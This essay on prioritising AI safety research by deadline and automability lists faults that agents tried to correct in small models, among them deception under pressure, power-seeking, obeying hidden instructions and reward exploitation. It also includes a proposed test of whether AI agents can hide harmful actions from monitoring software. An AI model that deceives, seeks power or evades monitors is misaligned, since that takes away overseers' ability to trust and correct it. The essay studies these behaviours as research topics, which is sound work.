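A ranking of research areas doesn't show when the results have to be ready. A five-year study can't help with a decision made in three years. It may also be unnecessary if an AI system could do the same study in a week by then. Short timelines are therefore a reason to prioritise quick work, and AI systems that do research are a reason to prioritise the work that AI will be slowest to learn.

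### What to do early and what to leave

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, set out the main considerations about timing in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. His reason for delay, which he calls nearsightedness, is that people know less about a threat's form and how to deal with it when the threat is further away. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

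Other work is more valuable if people do it early. Correcting a movement's direction early saves more effort, and people who learn skills early can use them for longer. Recruitment compounds, so an hour spent on it early could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so extra people can't fully make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about the need for sequence, because business examples suggested that a head start of a couple of years was enough.

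Course setting is mostly strategy research, so Ord's recommendation resembles the S-curve model's, but he attached dates to it. The surveys he used had median forecasts of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI. He therefore wanted about a decade of course setting, self-improvement and growth, followed by decades with more research on specific risks. That first decade is over, so by his argument research on specific risks should now get a larger share, especially if AI arrives earlier than those surveys suggested.

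In 2019 Rozendal and colleagues accepted that people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to act on their best current guess than to build a strategy from the top down. But they were very unsure when it would arrive, and they thought that hurried actions, such as raising the alarm without nuance, often do damage later. They judged that slow strategies probably had high expected value even after a discount for the chance of being too late, though they didn't estimate how large that discount should be.

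### How much more a slow project must be worth

Suppose the decisive period, after which new results come too late, arrives at a constant hazard rate *h* per year. The probability that it hasn't arrived after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). At a 20% hazard, a one-year project finishes in time with probability 0.82 and a five-year programme with probability 0.37. If late results are worth nothing, the programme's results must be about 2.2 times (0.82 / 0.37) as valuable as the project's for the two to have the same expected value.

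| Yearly hazard | Median arrival | One-year project in time | Five-year programme in time | How many times as much the programme must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 7 years | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 3½ years | 0.82 | 0.37 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 1.7 years | 0.67 | 0.14 | 5.0 |

These figures compare one project with one programme, but a researcher could attempt five short projects in the same five years. With no deadline, the programme would have to be worth all five to match them. At a 20% hazard, an average of 2.9 of the five would finish in time, and the programme would have to be worth 7.8 short projects. At 5%, it would have to be worth 5.5.

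If someone thinks hazards of 5% and 20% are equally likely, the programme finishes in time with probability 0.57 and the one-year project with probability 0.89, a ratio of about 1.5. This is below the midpoint of 1.2 and 2.2 because slow work gets most of its expected value from cases where AI comes late. Uncertainty about dates therefore supports Rozendal and colleagues to some extent, but it doesn't show that any particular strategy programme is worth one and a half times as much as a quick project, let alone seven times.

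### Current forecasts

Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, argues that people should take the spread of forecasts more seriously than any single date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within about a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord's median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. The two medians aren't strictly comparable, because Ord was forecasting AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In July, Ord told Wiblin that his median was still 2038, but that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

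Kokotajlo's median corresponds to a constant hazard of about 17% a year and Ord's to about 6%, close to the 20% and 5% rows of the table. Both forecasts have longer tails than a constant hazard implies, which strengthens the case for slow projects. Even Kokotajlo's forecast left a 37% chance that such AI would arrive after January 2033.

The AI Futures Project (2026), Kokotajlo's forecasting group, has a simple way to estimate when an earlier milestone will arrive, the point at which a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI made these engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that the milestone corresponded to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone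 would arrive around May 2028. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because the people who expected most from AI were less willing to take part. Starting from a speed-up of 1.2 instead of 2 would move the estimated date about a year later.

Forecasts also change within months. Earlier in the year, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Brendan Halstead gave it a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All the group's August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make them too early.

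Ord recommends some hedging against the early arrival of transformative AI, when people will be least prepared. He thinks that specialists in AI safety already do this, and may be overdoing it. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the field, China may have built a strong chip industry, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from regulation. Policy work tailored to today's companies and officials would then lose much of its value, while the ideas from a new research field or a good book could have had years to spread. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact, and that the chance of transformative AI within five years is about one in five. He now thinks he was wrong to treat the lack of time as a strong reason not to write another book.

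### What makes research easy to automate

AI systems that can do research affect the levels unevenly. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute lists five properties of a task that let AI take it over sooner: the output is easy to check, the specification is clear, feedback is fast, there are plenty of examples to train on, and the work doesn't require knowledge from many different fields.

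Running a standard set of tests on a new model has all five properties. In March 2026 Africa expected AI to do nearly all such well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, with exploratory work within one technical field following more slowly. He thought that over the next 18 months AI would only modestly speed up turning a vague worry into a precise question, perhaps by a factor of two. He thought judging which research directions matter would probably be the last task to be automated. For example, an AI could run an existing test for deception now, but somebody still has to define "deception" well enough that the test measures the right thing.

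Africa's evidence was much better for the easy tasks than for the hard ones. He called the quantitative evidence on forming precise questions thin. For strategic judgement, which was also his own team's main job, he relied mostly on the fact that nobody had claimed to automate it.

His categories don't match the order of directness. Training a standard interpretability tool on one layer of a model is easy to specify and check, but it is usually far from any decision. Negotiating with a government is the most direct kind of work, but nobody can practise it thousands of times with an automatic score. Drafting a legal clause is in between, since an AI can write one in seconds but its faults may not appear until a company exploits them. So AI won't simply take over the lower levels and leave people the higher ones.

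### One model, two experiments

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 relied mainly on the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, so comparing them shows how much the ease of checking matters.

As Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe, the agents in one experiment had scores to improve. They tried to correct ten faults in small language models:

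- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's stated belief;
- complying with harmful requests disguised to get round safeguards;
- obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes;
- seeking power for no good reason;
- deception under pressure;
- making claims that a source doesn't support;
- letting a person's demographic group affect what the model writes;
- revealing private information;
- exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
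- answering confidently when it doesn't know.

For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them out, seeing each other's results as they worked. Each attempt had about half an hour of training, with up to 48 hours in total. The score was the geometric mean of three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve even one of them. For instance, closing 40% of the gap to perfect behaviour on one benchmark and 10% on another gives √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%, rather than the ordinary average of 25%. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

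The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents never saw, which is good evidence that they hadn't just learned to pass particular tests.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people got only one attempt, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts, and the highest of 150 noisy scores is usually partly luck, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Giving new agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results, although all the agents had already read summaries of human research. The difference in cost may matter more than the difference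 in results, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers were paid $150.

In the other experiment, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

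The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help on the engineering. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The agents also spent less than half their AI budgets.

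Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa was one of the graders, so this evidence isn't fully independent of his forecast. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Newer models may do better. Halstead reports preliminary results suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts at judging which research will work, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

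Besides the presence of a score, the experiments differed in the agents' set-ups and the standards they faced. Still, the simplest explanation for the contrast is that the model was good at improving a score but poor at deciding what was worth doing without one. Both experiments were about technical research, so they are only indirect evidence about strategy and provide very little evidence about ethics.

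### Where should people work?

Africa concludes that people should move towards forming questions and choosing directions. Suppose a project takes a researcher 20 hours to plan and judge and 80 hours to carry out, and AI cuts the 80 hours to 8. She can finish 3.6 times as many projects in the same time, and planning and judging take up 71% of her time instead of 20%. A bad choice of question also wastes more work than before, because much more work follows from each choice.

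This is a good reason to stop hiring people mainly to run well-specified experiments, but a weaker reason to turn all of them into strategists. Few people may be good at setting directions, and they seldom get quick feedback on whether they are. Retraining also takes time. Someone who starts a four-year doctorate because AI is bad at strategy needs AI to stay bad at it for much longer than the 18 months that Africa was willing to forecast.

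People can also do useful work between strategy and routine experiments. Chen and colleagues suggest a process in which people choose or build the benchmarks, AI finds promising methods, and people refine those methods. Automated researchers can't measure their progress on a fault that is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it, so a researcher who works out how to measure the fault could direct thousands of hours of automated work.

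The opposite conclusion is that people should stay close to action because companies and governments are making decisions now. Ord's nearsightedness argument supports this more strongly as the danger gets nearer and its form becomes clearer. Rozendal and colleagues, despite their preference for strategy, also thought people might have to step in to limit the damage when others were about to do something hard to reverse. AI may make work close to action more valuable, because an adviser still needs a minister's trust even if AI can write her ten competent drafts in an afternoon. But that speed also makes written advice less scarce, so people with access or authority benefit more than others who work on policy.

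A third view is that strategy and philosophy can wait for better AI. Suppose a question would take philosophers three years, and in two years an AI will be able to answer it in a month. The AI would finish 11 months before the philosophers. If a decision that depends on the answer has to be made before the AI finishes, the philosophers would be too late as well. Human work on the question therefore looks worthwhile only if it produces something useful within about two years, or if people couldn't otherwise tell whether the AI's answer was right.

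### Why some alignment research is hard to check

Joe Carlsmith examined that last condition in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, a clear measure shows whether one attempt is better than another. In ordinary empirical science, people have to interpret the results, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy, forecasting the far future and much of strategy, people mostly have to evaluate answers by thinking and arguing, and no experiment shows who was right.

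Evaluation matters because developers can train AI on it, and because it lets them notice when the AI's work is bad. Without it, an AI may learn to give people the answers they like, or produce arguments they don't know how to assess. Human researchers also have some trouble judging conceptual work. Philosophers have disagreed about basic questions for centuries, and alignment researchers disagree about which work in their own field is good. A company that wanted to train an AI to do excellent conceptual research would first have to decide whose judgment to rely on.

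Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first, then use large amounts of it to improve ways of checking conceptual work done by AI. For example, automated researchers could test whether a debate between two AIs helps a person spot a bad argument, or study a model's internal workings for signs that it is misleading people. He thinks conceptual work could be easier to automate than empirical work in one respect, because it doesn't have to wait for experiments, and he already finds AI useful for discussing philosophy.

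The two experiments support the start of this plan more than the middle. Chen and colleagues' agents did well at "number go up" research. The agents failed on Kirgis and colleagues' questions, which were closer to ordinary science, an area where Carlsmith was fairly optimistic. The plan also needs time. Companies may automate research that makes AI more capable sooner than the harder parts of alignment, because capabilities research often has a clear score. That would leave less time to work out how to check research on those harder parts.

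### Questions that people must settle first

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give a reason not to hand the hardest judgements to AI even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding which research directions deserve resources, which is strategy research. If developers train AI on people's approval of such work, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice.

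Another priority is combining evidence that a new model is safe. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if the same AI designed all three and gave them the same blind spot, they could all miss it 20% of the time, which is 25 times as often. A company that assumed the errors were independent would then be far too confident that the model was safe, even if each test were as accurate as its designer claimed.

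In most sciences, researchers correct such errors by trying again. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because a mistaken safety assessment may lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. They want researchers to find better ways to supervise these tasks, or to train AI on easier ones and show that its good performance carries over to the harder ones.

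People can't leave every strategic question to AI, because some answers determine whether they should trust the AI. They have to decide how much evidence is enough before an AI takes over safety research, and who may stop it if the evidence gets worse. An AI can suggest answers, but accepting them because it seems trustworthy would assume what the evidence is supposed to establish. Some of these questions are about values, such as how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

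Even if this reply is right, people can postpone philosophy that nothing urgent depends on, as long as they could reverse any mistake the AI made. But a company that plans to hand over its alignment research to AI systems in 2028 needs people working on the standard of evidence now.

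## How can a researcher or funder compare projects at different levels?

A funder can compare grant applications from a philosopher, a strategist and an engineer by estimating how much each project would improve somebody's decision. Researchers can do the same when they choose what to work on. The estimates will be rough, but making them shows which guesses the choice depends on.

### The procedure

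Suppose an engineer proposes to test whether AI agents can hide harmful actions from the software that monitors them. She or her funder could assess the proposal like this:

1. Name the decision that the work could change, who will take it and by when. "Making AI companies more careful" isn't a decision. A developer's choice next March about whether its agents may change company code without a person's approval is one.
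2. Write down the steps from the result to the decision. The engineer has to finish the test, the developer's security team has to believe it, and whoever approves the agents has to see it before March.
3. Ask what finding would alter the choice. If the developer would go ahead whether the monitor missed 1% or 30% of the harmful actions, the test is worth nothing for this decision.
4. Check whether an unsettled question at a higher level could make the work useless or harmful. A reassuring result might persuade the developer to give its agents more power than anyone should give them yet.
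5. Estimate the chance of an informative result, the chance that the decision-maker uses it in time, and the value of the better decision.
6. Multiply the three estimates and compare the answer with those for other projects of the same cost.

Outsiders often don't know which decisions are coming. Dafoe advised DeepMind's leaders informally before he took a job there, and he told 80,000 Hours that working inside the company helps an adviser understand the decisions its leaders face. Most researchers can't join the organisation they hope to influence, but before starting a project they can ask someone there what result would change that organisation's plans.

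Writing out the steps also helps to estimate the chance that a project's results will be used. If each of five steps has a 63% chance of succeeding, given that the previous ones did, the overall chance is only 10%. The estimate should also allow for the risk that a slow project misses the deadline. But it may be too low, because a single list of steps can miss other routes to influence, especially for ideas that spread gradually.

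The value of the better decision is an average over all informative results, including those that only confirm the existing plan, which add nothing, as in the licensing law example. If one informative result in four would change the developer's plan, and each change would be worth 400 units, the value is 100 units. The estimate should also leave out any benefit that would have occurred anyway. If the developer's own staff would run the same test a month later, the engineer's test only provides the warning a month earlier, and should be valued for that alone.

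Doubts from the fourth step can reduce this value a lot. If there is a 30% chance that the changed decision would do as much harm as it was meant to do good, its average value falls from 100 to 40 (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100). At a 50% chance, the average value is zero, no matter how good the test is.

### Three invented projects

Suppose the engineer's test competes with two projects that cost the same. A philosopher wants to study how much the interests of AI systems should count. The answer could change how companies create and treat enormous numbers of these systems. A strategist wants to study whether a government should seek international limits on AI before regulating its own companies. All the numbers in this example are invented.

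| Project | Chance of an informative result | Chance of use in time | Value of the better decision | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values study | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Strategy study | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Technical test | 0.7 | 0.6 | 100 | 42 |

The values study ranks first even though it has only a one-in-200 chance of producing an informative result that somebody uses. The test is 84 times as likely to do so, but the decision it informs is worth a hundredth as much. If the inputs are right, a project with a product of 50 is twice as good as one with a product of 25, which can't be said of the expert survey's scores for importance times tractability.

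The inputs probably aren't right, so the funder should see what happens when she changes them.

| Change to one input | Values | Strategy | Test | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 42 | Values, test, strategy |
| Halve the values study's chance of use | 25 | 30 | 42 | Test, strategy, values |
| Double the strategy study's chance of use | 50 | 60 | 42 | Strategy, values, test |
| Halve the test's chance of use | 50 | 30 | 21 | Values, strategy, test |
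| Double the value of the test's decision | 50 | 30 | 84 | Test, values, strategy |

Five of the six possible rankings appear in the table, and combining the changes in the second and third rows produces the sixth. So a project's level doesn't determine its priority. A factor of two is a small error for guesses like these. The values study ranks above the test only if its chance of use is above 4.2%, and it's doubtful that anyone can tell a 4% chance from a 5% one.

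The figure of 10,000 is even less certain. Suppose the funder reached it by assuming a 90% chance that the better decision is worth 1,000 units and a 10% chance that it is worth 91,000. Then 91% of the study's expected value comes from the unlikely case. If she gave that case a 1% chance instead, the study's score would fall from 50 to 9.5, far below the other two. Her ranking of the three projects therefore depends on whether she gives a 1% or a 10% chance to something she has never observed.

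The test's score has less room for this kind of error because its probabilities are already high. If every probability were 1, the test would score 100 and the values study 10,000. A funder who picks the highest scores from hundreds of proposals will therefore tend to pick long shots that somebody has overrated. She can ask people with no stake in the project to make the estimates, and compare them with the record of similar work, such as how few promising findings in basic medical science led to licensed treatments. But rounding small probabilities down to zero would rule out most values research, whatever its merits.

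### Who does the work

The scores also depend on who does the work. If the engineer were a fifth as likely as the philosopher to get an informative result from the values study, the study would score only 10 for her, and she should run the test instead. Switching fields would also waste skills that took her years to learn.

Work that serves several plans needs a separate calculation for each. Suppose a regulator has a 20% chance of using the engineer's results for a different decision, where they would be worth 150 units. That adds 0.7 × 0.2 × 150 = 21 units, which raises the test's total to 63 and puts it ahead of the values study. Funders can easily undervalue narrow tools and measurements when an applicant describes only one use.

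A project may also teach a researcher something that improves her next one. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, thought in 2021 that this should count for more when strategy is unclear. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals for AI governance with other experienced people, and they agreed very little about which goals would do more good than harm. He therefore advised people to give extra weight to experimenting, finding out what they are good at and building skills. They could earn credibility over many years and use it once the strategy was clearer, ideally when people are making the most important decisions about AI.

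Muehlhauser warned that several people, including himself, had tried to provide strategic clarity without obviously succeeding. He suggested that newcomers who wanted to try should first work in government or at a leading AI company. Or they could answer a narrow question that someone with that experience had already identified as useful for action. One commenter disagreed, saying he had seen very little work on which goals to pursue and expected such work to be fairly tractable.

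The case for building skills is weaker than it was in 2021. Muehlhauser guessed that if the decisive period came this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Someone who starts now and plans to be influential in ten years could miss it. For most people early in their careers, pure preparation is probably a worse choice than a project that teaches them something and could also inform a decision within a year or two.

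Dafoe had given related advice in *#31*, a 2018 podcast episode by Wiblin and Harris. He thought the field was too uncertain about its core problems for newcomers to hunt for the single most important and neglected one. He advised them to get a feel for the research landscape first, then ask what they are comparatively good at, what interests them, whether they have an idea others have missed, and which scholars or policymakers they would work well with. After that, they should look for a modular project, one they can complete without solving everything around it. For example, a historian could study how countries came to share the CERN physics laboratory and draw lessons for cooperation on AI.

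Rozendal and colleagues cite this as different from their own view that the field should put strategy first. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Dafoe also said that disentangling the field's questions seemed to be the highest priority for research. His reservation was that it is hard to get many people to do it well. If only 20 people in a field of 500 are good at strategy, a recommendation to do more of it helps those 20 but misleads most of the others.

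Researchers can also use comparative advantage as an excuse for doing what they already know how to do. Dafoe warned social scientists against this, saying that the question should guide the research, not the method. The three estimates help to separate these considerations, because being good at a method raises the chance of an informative result but doesn't make the decision more valuable.

### Why a funder might spread money over levels

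If a funder could support any number of projects like the values study, each with the same expected value, she should support nothing else. Uncertainty alone isn't a reason to spread her money, because her estimates already account for it.

The most important reason is diminishing returns. Suppose she can afford three projects, and each further project at the same level is worth half as much as the one before. Three values studies are worth 50 + 25 + 12.5 = 87.5, while one project at each level is worth 122. But if the second and third values studies were worth 45 and 40, she should fund two values studies and the test. The best mix therefore depends heavily on how quickly returns fall, and funders rarely have good evidence about that.

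A funder with a very large budget reaches diminishing returns sooner, because it could use up the good projects at one level fairly quickly. Coefficient Giving, for example, committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. A donor who makes one grant a year doesn't need to copy its portfolio, and should usually look for work that larger funders are neglecting.

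Large funders can also tolerate more failures. Rozendal and colleagues recommend "hits-based giving" for strategy research, accepting that many grants will achieve little because a few successes can make up for the rest. One reader of their essay argued that a foundation with billions of dollars should sometimes spend a million on a project that most people think is crazy. Even large funders need patience, though. If each of 50 independent studies had the values study's one-in-200 chance of affecting a decision, there would still be a 78% chance that none of them did, so that result would be almost no evidence that the funder had chosen badly.

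Another reason to spread money is that people disagree about the kind of problem AI poses. Dafoe distinguishes three perspectives. If the main danger is a single superintelligent system that emerges quickly, funders should concentrate on technical safety and the few groups likely to build it. AI might instead develop as a varied ecology of systems, or as a general-purpose technology like electricity that changes economies and military power in many ways at once. There would then be more risky scenarios, and preventing harm would require more economists, political scientists and people who understand existing institutions. Dafoe concludes that the field needs a broad portfolio, but adds that this makes setting priorities harder, because funders then have to compare almost every subject.

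A funder can also learn from the projects she supports. Coefficient Giving typically gives new AI governance grantees $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then considers renewing the grant when it has more evidence of success. Two years is long enough to find out whether a developer used a safety test, but usually too short to find out whether a moral argument will change anything. A funder who renewed only grants with visible results would therefore gradually stop funding values research without intending to.

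### What funders say they look for

No major funder of AI safety research seems to publish a formula like the one above. In its call for governance projects, which closed on 25 January 2026, Coefficient Giving said it would assess applications as a whole. Its criteria were the plan for reducing catastrophic risk, the applicant's track record, strategic judgement, awareness of what could go wrong, cost-effectiveness and scale. It counted the time a project would take from other people, such as evaluators, as a cost.

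Several of its requests match steps in the procedure. It suggested that applicants consider the most likely results and check whether any would give strategists or policymakers a definite reason to act differently. It also said that good proposals often have a specific audience in mind and make clear whether the answers are likely to be tentative or robust. It didn't rank strategic analysis above or below detailed policy development.

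According to *How to apply*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) required proposals for its alignment grants to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and to come from a team that was likely to deliver. "Actionable" meant that the work had tangible outputs and that the applicants could explain how these would reach the people who need them. The criterion didn't restrict the programme to applied work. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications led to 60 grants, in subjects that included mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The innovation criterion is harder to defend. AISI wanted projects to go beyond incremental improvements, so a project to get three more developers to adopt an existing safeguard might do badly on this criterion even if it had the highest expected value.

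Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, wanted a plausible argument that success would meaningfully reduce the risks from the most advanced AI systems. A copy of its 2026 call on the grants website Granted AI lists common weaknesses in proposals, such as failing to say what would happen if the project succeeded and what people would learn if it failed. Asking about failure is useful because a study with a 10% chance of success may still be worth funding if its failure would save other researchers from trying the same approach.

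Funders' preferences also reflect what their staff can judge. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) marks eight of its 21 technical areas as favourites and sets a high bar for three, including conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI. Open Philanthropy explains that the list leans towards areas its evaluators know and isn't meant to show which are objectively most important. This is reasonable, since reviewers who can't tell good conceptual work from bad will fund more of the bad. But it also makes a rejection there weak evidence about the value of a philosopher's proposal.

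Coefficient Giving has since moved staff from its open governance call to looking for critical gaps itself. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post from inside the organisation, attributes the shift to shortening AI timelines and says the new approach takes far more staff time per dollar. This approach resembles the procedure in that the funder starts with what is missing and then looks for someone to supply it. But the funder's own view of strategy then determines more of what gets done, so a mistake in that view will affect more projects.

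### Signs of misuse

A path to impact is not much use if the applicant wrote it after choosing the project, because a determined person can connect almost any study to a good outcome. A reviewer can ask which other projects the applicant considered and why they seemed worse. Applicants can still revise the plan later, and AISI helped its shortlisted applicants do this after assessing their first proposals. But a clearer explanation of the same project shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of it.

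It is also a bad sign if the proposal names no decision-maker. Naming a broad group such as "policymakers" or "the AI safety community" isn't enough, because neither can make a specific decision such as whether to approve a company's agents in March. Exploratory research is a partial exception, because its purpose may be to find out which decisions matter. The researcher should say so, and the funder can treat the grant as a small bet on finding a better question.

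People misuse the order of levels when they use "foundational" or "practical" as praise. An applicant who calls a study foundational should be able to describe later work that would go worse without it, and one who calls a study practical should be able to name the person who would act on it. Reviewers can make the reverse mistake by rejecting a project as "too abstract" or "just engineering" before making any estimates.
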